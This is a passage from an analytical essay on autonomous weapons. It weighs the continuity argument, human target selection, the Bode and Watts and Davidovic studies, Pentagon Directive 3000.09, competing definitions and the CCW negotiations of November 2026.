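2. Since 1943, homing weapons have finished attacks without help from the people who launched them.
3. For decades, mines, the radar-hunting Harpy and ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx have attacked whatever fitted a description.
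4. Armies used all of these under the ordinary law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon.
5. New autonomous weapons do more of the same. They differ only in degree, so the existing law is enough.

Few people make the whole argument at once. In September 2020 the US delegation wrote of "substantial State practice in using autonomous functions and features" over decades. The political scientist Tom Watts quoted this passage to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. (He is not the Watts who wrote *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*.) The delegation also regularly implied that governments should not stigmatise autonomy, because it could help commanders carry out their intentions and spare civilians. Russia stated the argument's conclusion, that existing law already governs such weapons, in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference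 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Paul Scharre, a principal author of the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy, and Michael Horowitz used the Wren to object to loose definitions of autonomous weapons. The Wren was a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on the noise of a ship's propeller. If it counts as autonomous, they argued in a passage Gubrud quotes, then "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the fuss is about future weapons, and that a treaty can exempt old ones, much as a gun ban can exempt antiques.

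The history does not support the fourth step. In 1997 more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they thought the ordinary law had failed to protect civilians from them. Armed forces have also held back weapons that the law allowed, as the Royal Air Force did with the radar-only Brimstone in Afghanistan. The fifth step has a logical gap, because a difference of degree can justify a rule, as speed limits do for cars travelling at 30 mph and 100 mph.

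### Who chose the target

The usual reply to the continuity argument is that in most of the earlier cases a person chose the particular target, or at least a narrow area. The gun crew of 1905 could not see the enemy battery, but an observer had chosen it. A pilot who fires at a symbol on a display has chosen the aircraft it represents. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2021 that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target. Gubrud would not allow autonomous weapons to seek "generic target classes", such as anything shaped like a tank.

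An artillery barrage is weak support for the continuity argument, because people choose the ground and ordinary shells hit whatever is there. But the barrage is also a problem for the reply to that argument. BONUS submunitions fired at the same ground would attack only what resembles a vehicle, so they might kill fewer civilians than ordinary shells. Anyone who accepts the barrage but objects to BONUS therefore needs a reason other than the number of civilian deaths.

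In a long-range missile shot, the pilot's choice of target determines the result only while the missile's information is fresh. Twenty seconds after the last update, a target flying at 300 metres per second can be anywhere in a circle of 113 square kilometres. If other aircraft are scattered at random, averaging one per 1,000 square kilometres, the chance that at least one is inside the circle is 1 − e^(−0.113), or about 11 per cent. Five seconds after the last update, it is 0.7 per cent. The reply therefore fits a well-supported shot, but fits less well if the pilot has turned away early.

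The crew of a Harpy choose its target if they detect a particular radar and send the Harpy after it, but not if they send it to attack any radar of a certain type. The second use is also far more open-ended than an artillery barrage. If guns fire at a square 200 metres across, an observer can stop them at any time, so only the shells already in the air cannot be recalled, and they land within about a minute. A Harpy NG that patrols a square 20 kilometres across for nine hours covers 10,000 times the area for 540 times as long, which gives 5.4 million times as much room for unforeseen events. However, the Harpy needs a signal that few civilian objects send, whereas a shell can kill anyone nearby.

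The continuity argument is right that these cases differ in degree, but the differences can be enormous. A rule could limit the area and time in which a weapon operates without establishing that the Harpy is a wholly new kind of weapon.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, doubts that choosing a particular target matters morally. She imagines an operator who targets a man because he wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. A second operator draws a box on a map and has a machine attack anyone inside it who meets the same conditions. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between the two.

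Her argument depends on the information being equally good. The first operator can notice something nobody listed, such as the man dropping the launcher and raising his hands, but the machine would miss it. A short list may cover nearly everything that matters for incoming missiles or air-defence radars. A list for people is much harder to write, because they can surrender, be wounded or turn out to be children.

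### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Supporters of a treaty also use this history. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They also studied how operators and machines worked together in four sets of failures: the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the *Vincennes*, the Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft, and the shooting down by ground-based missiles of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

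Bode and Watts argue that automated air defence systems set a bad precedent, although diplomats tend to treat them as harmless because they operate within strict limits and at least 89 armed forces have them. Engineers automated one task after another, and operators went from controlling the system to supervising it. Their remaining role was small but "impossibly complex", since they had seconds to judge whether the machine was right about something they could hardly check. Armed forces got used to each change, and Bode and Watts think this led to an unspoken norm that a person who does very little still counts as being in control.

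That norm undercuts the "meaningful human control" that many diplomats are trying to write into law. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it became the centre of the debate. For Bode and Watts, such control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. Operators must also know enough about the situation and be able to question the machine's answer instead of trusting it too readily. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 seem to have met none of these conditions.

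The evidence for the historical claim is limited, but the three conditions are useful whether or not it is true. A catalogue of features describes what machines can do, but to show that practice lowered the accepted standard, one would need to compare what armed forces required of operators at different dates, for instance in their training manuals and firing rules. The four case studies are closer to actual practice, but Bode and Watts chose them because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often operators stopped a mistaken attack, which seldom makes the news.

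The catalogue's sources are also a problem. Tom Watts told the parliamentary inquiry that he and Bode had relied on publicly available material, including manufacturers' marketing, ministries' factsheets and news reports. He conceded that one cannot firmly conclude from this material whether a system's autonomous functions are in use, because outsiders cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. A manufacturer may exaggerate its product's autonomy to impress buyers, or play it down to reassure them.

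Older events fit the theory only partly. British gun crews on the coast in 1944 stopped identifying each flying bomb because an order reserved a belt of sky for the guns, which lowered the standard openly and all at once. In fighter aircraft, some control has returned to pilots. The computer in a 1950s interceptor released the rockets, while the pilot of a modern fighter decides when to fire the missile. Bode and Watts acknowledge that armed forces changed some operating practices after experts criticised the operator's role.

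American policy offers better evidence for them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. Officials did turn an existing practice into a written standard and then widen it, though they did so in public.

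### When a person makes the result worse

Davidovic agrees that human control is often an illusion, but she argues that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, safety cannot justify keeping a person there. Ship defences are her clearest example, because incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to help.

She also describes how testing can make human approval meaningless. Suppose a program recognises targets better than people do, but the people testing it refuse to trust it whenever the target is beside something that looks like a school bus. If the program was right each time, its developers will change the display to hide that object. Operators then agree with the program more often, and the results improve. But the developers have shaped the operators' decisions as well as the software, so the operators' agreement is hardly an independent check.

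Whether human review helps depends on how many of the objects a defence system is likely to face are friendly. Suppose a system prepares to fire at 100 objects, and a reviewer would stop 80 per cent of the mistaken shots but approve 5 per cent of the correct ones too late. If 90 of the objects are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft, the reviewer saves eight aircraft and lets four or five missiles through. For a ship with 300 people on board, that may do more harm than good. If 10 are missiles and 90 are friendly aircraft, which is closer to the situation in Iraq in 2003, the same reviewer saves 72 aircraft and lets through half a missile on average.

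Davidovic argues from examples, not measurements, so she establishes that a person can make things worse but not how often. The known failures include errors by both people and machines. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, while the Patriot crew accepted the system's wrong classification. Despite their different conclusions, Davidovic, Bode and Watts all think that an operator who merely approves what a machine proposes adds little. Bode and Watts want the law to require better conditions for the operator, while Davidovic would look for other safeguards or, in some cases, do without the weapon.

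### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed official attempt to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued the original in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it.

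A semi-autonomous weapon must be "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, but not a class of target such as every tank of a certain model. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets on its own, rank those that a person has selected, time the shot and home in.

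The directive counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those the operator selected. The category therefore depends on how the missile is used as well as how it is built. An AIM-120 with recent target updates qualifies easily, but one that a pilot fires without a radar track into airspace shared with friendly aircraft looks much less like a semi-autonomous weapon.

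A weapon that the directive classes as autonomous needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service, unless an exemption applies. The reviewers check, among other things, that it will finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for instructions. The directive sets no maximum time or area. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit such waivers, and notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

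Gubrud criticized the line in 2015, when only the first version existed. That version did not explain what selecting a target meant. An operator could apparently select one by name, place or physical description before the weapon began to search. Gubrud's main example was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can look for an enemy fleet, pick out a ship to attack and plan its approach without contact with anyone. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous. Gubrud wrote that, on this reasoning, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous, as long as a human had nominated its target.

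He proposed a simpler test, under which any weapon that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. Hitting the target its user intended shows only that the weapon has not malfunctioned yet.

The 2023 text addresses part of this criticism, because an operator can no longer select "any cruiser of this type" and call the result semi-autonomous. But an anti-ship missile sent after a particular flotilla could still count as semi-autonomous, because the crew have selected a specific group, even if the missile selects which ship to hit and has to identify which ships belong to the flotilla. Gubrud's own test is clearer but covers so much that he has to add a list of exceptions, including supervised defences against incoming munitions, and most of the argument would then be about those exceptions.

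### Broad definitions and old weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets, its "critical functions", without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood treat this and the American definition as versions of one standard view. Applied literally, the definitions and Gubrud's test classify familiar weapons as follows.

| Weapon and use | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross definition | Gubrud's test |
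|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage of unguided shells | Outside its scope | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| AIM-120 fired from long range at a tracked aircraft | Semi-autonomous, with suitable procedures | Not autonomous, because the pilot chose the aircraft | Autonomous |
| BONUS shells fired at a particular tank column | Semi-autonomous, with suitable procedures | Autonomous, because no person chooses the tank | Autonomous |
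| Harpy sent after any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Landmine | Outside its scope | Autonomous | Autonomous, but a matter for other treaties |

The BONUS shell illustrates a real disagreement between the directive and the Red Cross committee, despite their similar wording. Under the directive, an operator can select a group of targets and let the weapon choose among them, while the committee asks whether a person chose the specific target.

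Lundgren and Wood explain that the standard view includes decades-old weapons because its only test is whether a weapon can select and engage a target without a person, regardless of how. A pressure plate therefore qualifies, as does a neural network. Read strictly, the view also includes military dogs, and even soldiers if they count as parts of a larger weapon system. The word "can" also makes the view too narrow, because a broken weapon cannot select anything and so would fall outside the rules until someone repaired it.

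Governments can exclude the old weapons by defining "autonomous" more narrowly, but Lundgren and Wood consider this worse than including them. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Almost nothing met that standard, so Britain could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons. Other scholars call a weapon autonomous only if it can change its own internal states or rules. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon as the law requires, so adopting this definition would settle in advance whether autonomous weapons should be banned.

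They prefer a broad base definition that covers only machines, including broken ones, with details added as each purpose requires. A rule for weapons that hunt people could then differ from one for guns that stop missiles. This weakens both sides' use of history, because fitting the same base definition does not make a mine and a future drone swarm equally acceptable or equally worrying.

Their approach leaves the hard choices to whoever writes the details, and diplomats have made little progress on those details. Lundgren and Wood report that the UN expert group agreed in 2026 on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, close to the American one but with the added words "in a way that results in loss of life". They doubt that the added words narrow the definition much, since debris from a missile that a defence system shoots down can also kill someone.

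### The directive and the talks in late 2026

The US definitions quoted here come from the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 and may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text.

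Outside experts disagree about how much the directive should change. While the update was pending, Just Security argued that it needs tighter definitions, not an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring programs like Maven into the dispute even when a person launches every missile.

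The CCW's members met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections in addition to its argument about existing law.

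In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened over a week of negotiations. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and under a heavily qualified sentence, the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". This wording matched the continuity argument, since codifying existing law would be enough if autonomous weapons raised no new problem. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three those words had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

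The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Its members will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding. JURIST reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states wanting such rules must now seek them elsewhere. Opponents of landmines did so in the 1990s, after the CCW had agreed only to restrict mines. They won a ban within two years, but the United States and Russia never joined it.
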